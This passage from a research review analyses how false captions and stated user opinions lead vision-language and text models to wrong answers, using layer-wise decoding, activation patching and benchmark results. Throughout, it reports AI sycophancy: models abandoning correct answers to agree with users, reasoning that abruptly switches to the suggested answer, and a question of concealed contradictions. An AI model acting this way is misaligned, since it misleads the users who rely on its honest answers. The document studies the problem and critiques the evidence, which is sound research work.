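DoLa helped four of the five models, and it beat DeCo on all four. The override account does not easily explain this, because subtracting a layer that favours "yellow" should make "brown" more likely. DoLa may have chosen layers where no answer had formed yet, in which case we can infer little about overrides from its gains.

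*Seeing Right but Saying Wrong* (Song, Li and Yu, 2026) also subtracts an earlier layer, the one where attention to the image shifts most. Its main example is nearly the reverse of a late override: the probability of the correct answer, "white", rises steadily with depth, yet the model answers "pink". Across six question-answering datasets without deliberate false claims, the subtraction alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 55.53% to 56.92% and LLaVA-1.6-7B's from 66.52% to 68.68%.

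Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD), which uses no intermediate layers, also came close to CALRD in some cases. VCD compares the model's output on the real image with its output on a distorted copy. When LLaVA-1.5 sampled its answers, VCD raised its Conflict-VQA accuracy from 38.76% to 42.40%, and CALRD raised it to 43.40%.

CALRD's advantage over DeCo is the best evidence that selective correction helps, but the comparison may not be entirely fair to DeCo. Wang and colleagues chose DeCo's default range, layers 20 to 28, for 32-layer models and advise adjusting it for other model families. *SAKED* (2026), which describes a related method, reports that its best layers were 26 to 30 in LLaVA-1.5 and 16 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL, so DeCo's default would probably be a poor fit for the Qwen models.

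The two papers also disagree about DeCo's score on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, Li and colleagues list DeCo's F1 score as 83.8, below CALRD's 84.5, while Wang and colleagues report 86.7 for DeCo. Both papers give 82.2 for the uncorrected model.

### Why most errors remain

The 7% to 13% of errors repaired can't be compared directly with the 85% of failures that shift towards the claim, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 85% covers only questions that LLaVA-1.6 reliably answered with an accurate caption, while the accuracy figures cover the whole dataset.

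Many errors in the whole dataset have nothing to do with the false caption. LLaVA-1.6 got 45.1% of questions wrong even when the caption stated the correct answer. Comparing CALRD's gain with the accuracy that each model lost when the caption became false gives a fairer measure:

| Model | Points lost to false captions | Points gained with CALRD | Gain as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 11.1 | 4.5 | 41% |
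| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 228% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15.6 | 4.5 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 1.8 | 12% |

On this measure, CALRD looks fairly successful for LLaVA-1.6, the model used for the published layer curves. The LLaVA-1.5 result is suspicious, because CALRD's gain was more than twice the loss from the false captions. The net loss may understate how many answers the captions changed, but CALRD probably also repaired errors that the captions did not cause. Running CALRD with accurate captions would show whether it did, but Li and colleagues do not appear to have reported that test.

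By contrast, false captions account for about 64% of Qwen3-VL's errors, but the method recovered very few of them.

One possible reason is that CALRD misses overrides. Its blend can be too weak, as in the worked example, or its chosen layer can favour the wrong word. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with DeCo. In layers 20 to 28, the most probable candidate word was a real object 61.69% of the time, so the method would have promoted a wrong word in more than a third of cases. Widening the range to layers 15 to 28 raised the share of real objects to 71.14%.

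Alternatively, many of the errors may have been early redirections, which left CALRD nothing to restore. The small changes in answer that Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted with coloured shapes fit this explanation.

The image-consistent answer may also be present but weak. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* used 197 pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. A trained probe measured how strongly each layer favored the true count over the one the model had learned to expect. At layers 12 to 23 of a 36-layer Qwen model, the change in this preference between paired pictures hardly predicted the change in the output, but from layer 24 onwards it predicted it much better. The middle layers held a readable count that had little influence on the answer, and CALRD, which does not use a trained probe, might barely detect it.

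### What a perfect choice of layer would show

An oracle test would separate these explanations. For each error, it would check whether any layer ranks the known right answer first. The share of errors with such a layer is the most that could be fixed by picking one layer and using its top answer. If that share were 80% for Qwen3-VL, CALRD's small gain would mean that its detector or its blending works badly. If it were 15%, most of the errors were probably never overrides.

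The test would need the same safeguards against chance as the log-ratio: a baseline from unsupported colours, and the best layer chosen on separate questions. Researchers should also count how many correct final answers become wrong when that layer's answer replaces them.

No one appears to have reported an oracle test for false captions. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports an oracle test for text-only models, but that test uses how closely each layer matches the final one to measure how early a model could stop, whether or not the answer is right.

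The closest result is from *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026), which examined errors on POPE, where the prompts make no false claim. For 200 errors from each of three models, Zhang checked whether any layer in a range of middle layers ranked the right answer first. At least one did in 74.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.5, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 68.5% for InternVL3.

Splitting the errors by answer weakens the support these shares give to late override. When a model wrongly answered "no", a middle layer ranked "yes" first in 95% to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", a middle layer ranked "no" first in fewer than 5%. The middle layers seem to favour "yes" whatever the picture shows, which makes them right whenever the correct answer is "yes". The Jacobian-lens experiment on LLaVA-1.5 found the same bias.

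Zhang then added layer 12's logits to LLaVA-1.5's output. This repaired 122 of the 142 errors where the model had said "no" and a middle layer favoured "yes", but none of the 51 errors where the model had wrongly said "yes". Zhang needed the right answers to choose which errors to treat, and reports that applying one correction to the whole benchmark does not raise net accuracy. A method that mostly pushes answers towards "yes" can therefore reach an 86% repair rate on selected errors.

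He also copied hidden states from correctly answered questions into the failed ones at these layers, and almost no answers flipped. But he changed only one position at a time, so the result may only mean that the model was still using the image tokens.

### Gains without a false claim

CALRD improved POPE scores in all five models. With greedy decoding, InstructBLIP's F1 score rose from 80.0 to 85.4 and Qwen3-VL's from 88.5 to 91.6. Li and colleagues suggest that late override may not be limited to conflicts between image and text. If it is, CALRD must also be correcting other kinds of error.

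The POPE gains might also come from a change in how often the models answer "yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed this for other decoding methods, including VCD. On one part of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to only 39.2% of questions, although half of the correct answers were "yes". VCD raised the share to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave gains comparable to those of the decoding methods.

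Yin and colleagues did not test CALRD or DeCo. Reporting the share of "yes" answers before and after CALRD would show whether the same thing happened. A push towards "yes" is less likely to explain the Conflict-VQA gains, because the claimed answer to its object-presence questions is always "yes", and such a push would make errors on these questions more common.

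## What changes when a user states the false belief

A user who writes "I think the banana is brown" and a caption that calls the banana brown both put the same wrong answer into the prompt. Layer-by-layer decoding could show whether the two affect the model in the same way, but most existing results come from text-only models answering exam and trivia questions. For questions about images, researchers have mainly counted how often models change their answers.

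In the text-only readings, the user's answer is usually the first to lead. This looks more like early redirection than late override, with partial exceptions.

### Opinions, assertions and requests

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) compares several ways of presenting the same wrong answer about an image. It tests five models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions cover clock faces, pathology images, maths diagrams and photographs that invite racial stereotypes.

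The test reused the questions that each model had answered correctly without pressure, with the wrong answer added. The user asserted it outright, presented it as a belief, expressed confidence in it, claimed authority, or appealed to what other people think. This pressure came in the original prompt or in a second message after the model had answered. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the user's, averaged across the five models.

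| Form of pressure | In the original prompt | After the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Social consensus | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Stated belief | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Expressed confidence | 24.0% | 23.8% |

Of the five forms of pressure, a flat assertion is the closest to a false caption, and in the original prompt it changed almost twice as many answers as a stated belief. It also had the largest effect when the researchers reworded each form in three other ways. Adding "I think" therefore seems to weaken a false claim about an image. A hedged opinion may provide less evidence than a plain statement, or developers may have trained these models to resist sentences that look like user opinions. Counting answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

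Text-only results on wording are mixed. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, first-person opinions ("I believe") produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than third-person ones ("they believe"), and a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. But Feng and colleagues found that a suggestion from "a Stanford professor" usually had a larger effect than one from the user. The source of a claim and its grammatical person both seem to matter, and how much each matters varies by model.

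Older vision-language models could defer to users much more than to captions. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-SY, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from TDIUC, which also supplied the questions for Conflict-VQA. A model first chose one of four options. The user then asked it, in a suggestive, polite or forceful tone, to answer again with a particular wrong option.

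LLaVA-1.5 gave in to the user's false belief 94.6% of the time, averaged over the three tones. The false captions in Conflict-VQA lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model can clearly be barely affected by one and still give in almost every time on the other.

In MM-SY, the user asks for a specific answer, which is stronger than stating a belief. A model trained to follow instructions may comply even if it would still describe the picture correctly. LLaVA-1.5 also accepted 98.6% of the user's corrections when its first answer was wrong, so it seems to have followed the user whether the user was right or wrong.

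### Whether the correct answer ever leads

Two text-only lens studies tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions from the same exam collection. Their layer readings are more alike than their descriptions of sycophancy suggest. *When Truth Is Overridden* calls it an override of learned knowledge, while Chen and colleagues describe an opinion that steers the model as it is still finding an answer.

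In *When Truth Is Overridden*, the researchers decoded the logits of the four answer letters at each layer and converted them to a score. With l for an option's logit, and the minimum and maximum taken over the four options:

score = (l − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

At each layer, the highest-scoring option gets 1 and the lowest gets 0. When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead at around layers 16 to 19. With a wrong opinion, the user's answer rose over those layers and was dominant by about layer 19. According to the paper, the model in this condition "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer".

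Here, "override" means that the model answers correctly without the user's opinion in the prompt but incorrectly with it. In a late override, the correct answer would lead at an earlier layer of the run that includes the opinion. It does not, so these curves fit early redirection better.

The score also makes early readings look more decisive than they are. Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 become scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, although the softmax gives each option a probability between 24.6% and 25.4%. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the probabilities.

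For three models, the table gives the probability of the correct answer just before the layer at which answers become readable, on prompts without an opinion. Chance is 0.25.

| Model | Last layer before an answer is readable | Probability of the correct answer there | First layer above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.23 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 0.31 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 0.21 | 28 |

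These layers help explain the text-only study in which the prompt attributed a wrong hint to a physician. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the hinted answer overtook the correct one at the layer where the correct answer first becomes readable without a hint. The questions and prompts differed, but the match suggests that the hint determined which answer appeared, and that the correct answer had barely formed when the hinted one overtook it.

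### How an opinion acts before any answer is readable

Chen and colleagues divide the process into two steps. In opinion registration, the model writes the user's opinion into the hidden state at the answer position. In answer retrieval, it writes a candidate answer there in a form that the output matrix can convert into a word or letter. The logit lens can detect only answer retrieval.

To find the earlier step, they patched the hidden state at the answer position from a run without an opinion into a run with a wrong one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back. With Δ for the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one:

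recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

Suppose Δ is +4 without the opinion and −2 with it. If patching one layer brings Δ to −0.5, the recovery is 1.5 / 6, or 25%. A recovery of zero means the hidden state at that layer has not yet contributed to the change in answer.

Another comparison changed the answer without adding an opinion. It swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so that a model still answering correctly would give a different letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching into these runs had almost no effect before layer 17, where the recovery jumped, whereas patching into the runs with an opinion began to work at around layer 12. This difference is the evidence that the opinion reaches the answer position several layers before any answer does.

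The invented model from earlier can show why the lens misses the user's opinion. If each hidden state had a third entry that the output matrix ignored, a head could write "the option the user named" into that entry, and a later layer could use it to retrieve "brown". The lens would give the same reading whatever the third entry contained.

A second experiment suggests that the model stores the opinion roughly as a reference to something in the prompt. The researchers identified early attention heads that carry the opinion and later ones that retrieve the answer. They copied the output of individual heads from one trivia question into an unrelated one, where the user had stated a different wrong answer. Copying a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely, while copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. This difference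 is expected if opinion heads carry a reference such as "the user's choice", which, unlike a complete answer, should not keep its meaning in another prompt.

The early heads do more than repeat a letter from the prompt. In one test, the user described an answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named a letter. The overlap was also eight of ten when the questions had free-form answers, and when the user gave the opinion in a second message after the model had answered correctly.

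In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the output of the four most influential of these heads with their output from the opinion-free run cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Replacing ten heads reduced the share to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off a single head in Llama raised accuracy by up to 44 points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion and lowered it by at most 6 points when it didn't.

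If this account is right, decoding methods that restore a middle-layer answer would do little against a stated opinion, because the answer position never held the correct answer. The correct answer may still be available at other tokens. Chen and colleagues propose that the model normally retrieves it from the tokens of the correct option, and that the opinion makes the model retrieve from a different option. In a vision-language model, the equivalent source might be the question tokens or the image tokens. Those tokens could hold good evidence that the banana is yellow without the model ever moving it to the answer position.

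Their design has two features that make redirection easier to find. When several wrong opinions could change an answer, they used the one that changed it most, which favours cases where the user's answer won by a wide margin. Results might differ where the margin was smaller. The published lens curves also track answer letters, which can hide an early lead for the correct word, as in the MoGround study of irrelevant captions. The free-form questions have no answer letters, but the researchers used these questions only for patching.

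Training a model to be an assistant seems to strengthen the early step. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before that training, with the wrong answer stated as a fact. Seven of its ten most influential early heads were also in the top ten of the trained version, so the tendency to take an answer from the prompt comes partly from ordinary text training. But the trained version's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), while the later retrieval heads were almost unchanged.

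### Doubt without an alternative answer

A user can also push back without proposing an answer, for example by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model has already given an answer that the pushback could displace, and the evidence looks more like suppression of a correct answer.

When Chen and colleagues used this kind of pushback on Llama-3.1-8B, only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for a stated opinion. Linear probes could read the original correct answer from several of the heads that mattered only under pushback. The researchers conclude that these heads suppress that answer. The probes alone do not prove this, but patching showed that the heads contribute to the change.

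In a two-turn test such as MM-SY, the correct answer is already in the conversation as text, and the model can read it from there at any layer. The answer therefore does not have to form in the middle layers and then be overridden near the output. If a lens showed the correct answer leading early, the model might have copied it from the previous turn, so the reading would not show that the model had worked out the answer again.

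Under this kind of pushback, Llama-3.1-8B changed 38.6% of its correct answers and Mistral-7B changed 10.7%. Gemma-2-9B changed 0.8%, too few to analyse.

### A middle-layer peak in smaller models

Some text-only evidence supports a late override. Pandey gave models prompts of the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?" and sorted the responses to wrong beliefs by whether the model agreed. He used a logit lens to decode how strongly the model preferred one verdict over its opposite at each layer. He subtracted the average for sycophantic answers from the average for correct ones, using 200 pairs of prompts per model.

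He argues that if the model computes the right verdict and later overrides it, this gap should peak before the last layer and then shrink.

| Model | Layers | Largest gap | Where | Gap at the output | Excess of the peak over the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | Layer 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | Layer 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | Layer 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

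Gemma-2-2B shows the expected middle-layer peak. Mistral's peak comes so late that it barely counts as middle-layer, and Llama-3.1-70B has none. Pandey suggests that a distinct override in small models gives way to a more distributed process in large ones. But there is only one model at each size, each from a different developer, so size is only one of several possible explanations.

A peak in the gap is also weak evidence that the sycophantic answers were ever on course to be correct. Suppose the average preference for the correct verdict in a middle layer is +14 for the model's correct answers and −6 for its sycophantic ones, a gap of 20. At the output the averages are +5 and −4, a gap of 9. The gap has shrunk by more than half, although the sycophantic answers on average favoured the wrong verdict at both layers. Plotting the sycophantic answers separately would show whether they ever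 favoured the correct verdict.

Pandey shuffled the labels to set a chance threshold, and the real gap exceeded it at 15 of 27 readings in Gemma, 25 of 33 in Mistral and 25 of 81 in Llama. The two groups therefore differ at those layers, but the shuffling does not test whether the fall after the peak is larger than expected by chance.

His main evidence that models detect false beliefs comes from attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the heads that distinguished true from false statements largely overlapped with those that responded to a user's wrong opinion. Switching off 13 shared heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on factual statements (69% to 70%). In Qwen3-8B, switching off the shared heads instead lowered agreement by 61 points, so their role in the final answer appears to depend on the model.

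These prompts ask the model to judge the user's answer, which it can do correctly without working out the right answer itself. A head that signals an error is enough to reject "brown", but it doesn't identify "yellow" as the correct answer.

### Layer evidence from LLaVA-1.5

In MM-SY, Li, Ji and colleagues looked inside LLaVA-1.5 under pressure from a user, before and after reducing its sycophancy. An instruction to be confident lowered its sycophancy rate from 94.6% to 87%, fine-tuning on examples of resisting the user lowered it to 25%, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 5%. The model also became less willing to accept valid corrections. It accepted 88% of them with the instruction, 42% after fine-tuning and 2% after training on answer pairs, so the last version rejected almost everything the user proposed.

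The researchers then trained linear probes to predict whether the model should agree with the user. Hidden states differed most between the original and modified models in the late layers, where the modified models also paid more attention to the image tokens. Increasing that attention directly, without retraining, also reduced sycophancy.

They conclude that too little attention to the image in the late layers causes sycophancy. Their results are compatible with a late override but do not demonstrate one. The probes decode the decision to agree, not the image-consistent answer or the user's claimed answer. Comparing a model before and after training shows where training changed it, which may not be where the error began. A model could learn to correct an early shift toward the user's answer by attending to the image again near the output.

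A better test would apply the logit lens to the first and second turns of these same conversations. It would show whether "yellow" still leads in the middle layers after the user proposes "brown", or whether "brown" leads from the first layer where any answer is readable.

### Answers that flip during written reasoning

All of these lens readings use a single token position, the one from which the model gives its answer or verdict. Many current models first write out their reasoning, which may run to hundreds of tokens. Their first token is then something like "Looking", and by the time they answer, the reasoning is part of their input. A lens reading at the first token or at the answer can miss a change that happened during the reasoning.

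An invented series of log-ratios for the banana shows the problem. Positive values favour "yellow":

| Point in the reasoning | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Halfway | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| End | −1.0 | −2.5 |

At each point, the later layers only strengthen a preference already present in the middle layers, or form one where there was none. Someone who decoded only the final position would find "brown" ahead throughout the layers and report an early redirection. But the model favoured the correct answer, "yellow", halfway through its reasoning and lost it between tokens, which decoding the layers at the final position would not reveal.

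Feng and colleagues looked for such changes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using text-only questions and a tuned lens for each model. They divided each reasoning trace into ten equal parts and, at each point, compared the logit of the suggested answer with the logit of the answer the model gave without any suggestion. They sorted the questions into four groups, according to whether the model followed the suggestion when it answered directly and whether it did so when it reasoned first.

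When reasoning corrected a sycophantic answer, the readings moved steadily away from the suggestion. When reasoning introduced sycophancy, they moved steadily towards it. When the model was sycophantic both times, they leaned further towards it, and when the model resisted both times, they stayed stable. The researchers conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and is not fixed by the prompt.

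Grouping the answers produces part of this pattern, as it does when researchers sort answers into failures and successes, because it largely determines where each group's readings start and end. The gradual, one-way movement in between is more informative, although averaging can make sudden flips look gradual if they happen at different points in different questions.

At the first output token, before the model had written any reasoning, the readings also leaned less towards the suggested answer when the prompt asked for reasoning than when it asked for a direct answer. In the last layer, though, they still leaned towards the suggestion overall.

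The suggestion had a large effect on most models' answers. The table shows how often each model switched to the suggested wrong answer, as a percentage of the questions with a definite answer that it got right without a suggestion.

| Model | User's suggestion, direct answer | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
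| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning prevented about three quarters of the switches, so a lens study of its direct answers would describe many failures that do not happen when the model reasons first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, switched more often with reasoning.

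The written text is an unreliable guide to these changes. When reasoning removed a sycophantic answer, the text most often didn't mention the suggestion. In sycophantic answers to factual questions, the most common pattern was for the text to support another answer, or none, before the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggested one. This resembles a late override, except that the change happens over the course of the text rather than across layers.

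Abrupt switches of this kind seem to be rarer in the newer vision-language models that Islam and colleagues tested. A panel of three AI judges rated whether the reasoning was sycophantic and, separately, whether the answer was. The two rates differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points when the pressure came in the original prompt and 0.8 when it came in a second message, so the models seldom reasoned correctly to the end and then gave the user's answer. But reasoning that began correctly and shifted to the user's view midway would also count as sycophantic, so these figures do not show how often a correct answer came first.

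The judges also marked the type of sentence where the reasoning first went wrong, though they agreed less reliably on this. On the clock questions, it was most often a sentence describing the image. A model under pressure may therefore misdescribe the position of the hands and then reason correctly from that false description.

To test whether the reasoning determines the answer, the researchers replaced the sycophantic reasoning of three models with the correct reasoning each had written without pressure. They kept the image and the user's claim in the prompt and had the models write only the final answer. They used questions where all five forms of pressure had succeeded. The models returned to the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on the maths diagrams and 31.4% on the pathology images.

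The maths result may simply reflect the model copying the answer from its own text, since a correct chain of reasoning about a maths problem usually states the solution, or comes close to it, by the end. Cutting off the restored reasoning before it reached the solution would test this.

The pathology result is more relevant to the banana, because both kinds of question depend on reading something from the image with little derivation. On the pathology questions, most answers still matched the user's claim even though the model had its own correct reasoning in its context. Across the two datasets, recovery was least common after a flat assertion, at a rate 24.6 points below that of the other four forms of pressure.

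## Whether the intermediate signal is a formed answer or only a detected mismatch

A model that only detects a mismatch between a caption and an image has no correct answer that could later be overridden. Two medical studies of false text about an image reach different conclusions about whether their models formed a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their models had the correct diagnosis before the text overrode it, while Eldagla and colleagues conclude that theirs never resolved the conflict.

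### A reversal midway through Hulu-Med

Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Hulu-Med 4B and InternVL3.5 4B, which both have 36 layers. They used binary questions about radiology images and added a sentence of "evidence" asserting the wrong answer. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly both without an added sentence and with one asserting the right answer.

On VQA-RAD, one of the paper's two radiology datasets, Hulu-Med followed the false sentence in 33% of cases when it opened the prompt, 45% when it came just before the question, and 98% when it came just before the answer. The researchers report keeping only questions on which the false sentence changed the answer. These figures must include other questions, since otherwise all three would be 100%, so it is unclear which questions the layer readings cover.

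A tuned lens trained on medical text tracked the two answers through the layers. Without the false sentence, the correct answer led at every layer of Hulu-Med. With it, the correct answer led at first but gradually lost its lead between layers 18 and 25 (50% to 69% of the way through the model). The published trajectories cover only Hulu-Med 4B on VQA-RAD, so there is no equivalent result for InternVL3.5.

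This decoding reads out two specific answers, so it is much better evidence of a formed answer than a probe for conflict would be. The tuned lens is biased towards the final answer, which makes an early lead for the other answer harder to dismiss. A growing bias towards "yes" can't explain the whole reversal, because the false text caused errors in both directions. Hulu-Med answered "no" to 36.6% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", and "yes" to 53.2% of those whose correct answer was "no".

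The early lead is less convincing because, as in the curves for LLaVA-1.6, it began too early for the picture to be a likely cause. Filtering for questions that the model answers correctly could produce such a lead. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 "no" questions right but only 25 of 50 "yes" questions. The filter keeps those 70 questions. If the early layers favour "no" by one logit whatever the picture shows, the correct answer leads by an average of (45 − 25) / 70, or about 0.29 logits. Separate curves for the two answers would show whether this happened.

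An appendix applies the lens to individual attention heads, and the false text again moves their preference from the correct answer towards the wrong one. (The appendix subtracts the two answers in the opposite order from the main text, so a positive margin there favours the correct answer.) The appendix's plots compare prompts with and without the conflict but don't track the preference across layers, so they don't show that the correct answer led first.

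### How late the reversal is

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that cause the reversal. They patched hidden states from a clean run, without the false sentence, into the run that contained it, one layer at a time and for about eight tokens around the answer position. With δ for the wrong answer's lead over the correct one, each layer's score is:

S(l) = |δ with false text − δ clean| − |δ after copying layer l − δ clean|

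If δ is −3 on the clean prompt and +2 with the false text, the text moved the preference by 5. If copying a layer brings δ back to −1, the remaining gap is 2, so the layer scores 5 − 2 = 3.

In Hulu-Med, the layer scores peaked at layers 12 to 17. Fewer than 1% of all heads had a strong effect on the conflict, and these were in layers 12 to 22. Heads in the last four layers had almost no individual effect. The layer scores were still high there, as expected, because copying the clean hidden state at the end of the model restores the clean answer whatever caused the error.

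So the false text was already affecting the model about six layers before the claimed answer began to take the lead. The reversal is "late" only in the sense that the correct answer led before it. The claimed answer was ahead from about layer 25 onward. In Li and colleagues' study of false captions, the median transition layer was at 75% of the model's depth, which would be layer 27 in Hulu-Med. A decoding method that took its correction from that layer would probably strengthen the wrong answer.

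The choice of questions also affects how late the process appears to occur. When the researchers relaxed the filter so that Hulu-Med could answer only half of the questions without the false text, the selected heads shifted to layers 14 to 27 and 32 to 35, and few of them had been selected before. They interpret the later heads as reflecting difficulty and commitment to an answer more than the conflict. A study that includes many questions its model cannot answer might therefore place an override too near the output.

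When the false sentence came just before the question, switching off six of the selected heads reduced the share of answers that followed it from 45% to 14%.

### A conflict signal that outlasts the error

The same study contains a direct comparison between a mismatch signal and the eventual answer. Zhu and colleagues trained two linear probes on the hidden state at each layer. One predicted whether the prompt contained conflicting text, and the other predicted whether the model would follow it. The conflict probe levelled off at around layers 17 to 21, with an AUROC above 0.97. The probe for following the text peaked three to five layers later, at a macro F1 score of about 0.85 to 0.87. (Macro F1 is an accuracy measure that weights both outcomes equally.)

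The paper describes this as detecting first and committing later. The gap of a few layers is hard to interpret because the two probes have different tasks and are scored with different measures. The conflict probe was also trained to distinguish prompts containing false text from clean prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the added sentence without comparing it with the image. Training it on true versus false sentences would remove that shortcut.

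After the researchers switched off the selected heads, the model now usually gave the correct answer. The conflict probe detected the conflict from the model's hidden states as well as before, while the other probe got much worse. The signal the conflict probe detects can therefore accompany either answer, so finding it in a model that answers "brown" is little evidence of whether "yellow" was ever the leading answer.

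### Four models that never reported a contradiction

Eldagla and colleagues asked their four models directly whether the visual evidence in each X-ray supported the mismatched report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The table gives the range of results across three kinds of mismatch, such as a normal X-ray with an abnormal report.

| Model | Supports | Contradicts | Inconclusive | No valid verdict |
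|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21–39% | 0% | 0% | 61–79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49–74% | 0% | 0% | 26–51% |
| InternVL2-8B | 79–99% | 0% | 0.4–15% | 0–6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 99–100% | 0% | 0–0.8% | 0% |

The zeros do not all have the same cause. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly failed to produce a verdict in the required format, so its result provides little evidence about contradiction. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the format every time and almost always endorsed the wrong report.

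The weak probe signal, an AUC of 0.64 to 0.65 in all four models, could mean either that the model reaches the verdict "contradicts" but something suppresses it (concealment), or that the model never settles the conflict (uncertainty). The researchers ran two tests on InternVL2-8B to distinguish these explanations.

One test used steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model generates its answer. The researchers averaged the hidden states for mismatched pairs, subtracted the average for matching pairs, and added the difference at increasing strengths. They reasoned that if a hidden "contradicts" verdict existed, amplifying the conflict signal should bring it out. The share of "contradicts" answers stayed at 0% at every strength, while "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. The percentages in this test all fit a sample of 59 pairs, which would make the rise five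 answers.

The other test removed the "inconclusive" option, in case the model had been using it to avoid answering "contradicts". InternVL2-8B then answered "contradicts" for 3% of the abnormal reports paired with normal X-rays and for none of the other mismatches. It gave the same answer for 1.3% of the matching pairs, so the 3% is barely above its false-alarm rate.

The paper concludes that the models are uncertain and are not hiding a known contradiction. As further support, it reports slightly lower attention from the text to the image for mismatched pairs.

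The two tests are evidence against a hidden contradiction that would be easy to elicit, but they are weaker evidence against concealment in general. A model that suppresses contradictions out of deference to the report would presumably still do so when "inconclusive" is no longer available. Steering depends on having the right vector, and the researchers call theirs coarse. The difference between the two averages could include features of the reports unrelated to a verdict, such as how often they describe an abnormality.

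Positive evidence for uncertainty is also limited. The entropy of the model's output, the most direct measure of uncertainty in the study, did not distinguish mismatched from matching pairs (AUC 0.466). Qwen2-VL-7B showed almost no hedging. "Unresolved" may describe these models better than "uncertain", since a model can fail to compare an image with a report and still answer confidently.

The study has several other limits:

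- It covers one domain, chest X-rays, and only InternVL2-8B received the steering and forced-choice tests.
- The probe signal is weak. BiomedCLIP, a simpler model that scores how well a medical image and a text match, reached an AUC of 0.595 on the same task as InternVL2-8B's 0.638.
- The probes read a single layer, the one before the last, so a stronger signal earlier in the model would have gone unnoticed.
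- The researchers did not decode any answers with a lens.
- They did not check whether the models could read the X-rays without a report.

The lack of a capability check matters most for the question of override. If LLaVA-1.5 cannot detect an abnormality in an X-ray, it has no image-consistent answer for the report to override, and the weak probe signal may reflect poor encoding. Eldagla and colleagues leave this check, a text-only version of the probe and a readout of the logits to future work.

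This difference in selection may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues analysed only questions that their models could answer, so a correct answer was available in every case, while Eldagla and colleagues kept every X-ray. The models also differed. Most of Zhu and colleagues' models were built for medicine, while Eldagla and colleagues used older general-purpose ones. Both conclusions could be right about the cases each group studied.

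### A correction to a claim about split beliefs

A probe can be almost perfectly accurate without revealing anything about the answer. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open-weight models 1,000 questions each about images, then replaced every image with a black rectangle and asked again. The prompts contained no false claims or user opinions.

The researchers checked whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, whether it changed the model's output distribution, and whether the model gave an answer anyway. They call the combination of all three "visual sycophancy" and say that such a model has split beliefs. The term is narrower here than usual, since the model is not agreeing with anyone.

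Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of the 9,000 cases and no refusals. The corrected figures are 28.1% for visual sycophancy and 47.8% for refusals. The researchers had made a mistake in deciding whether a model had given an answer, and they corrected it without rerunning any experiment.

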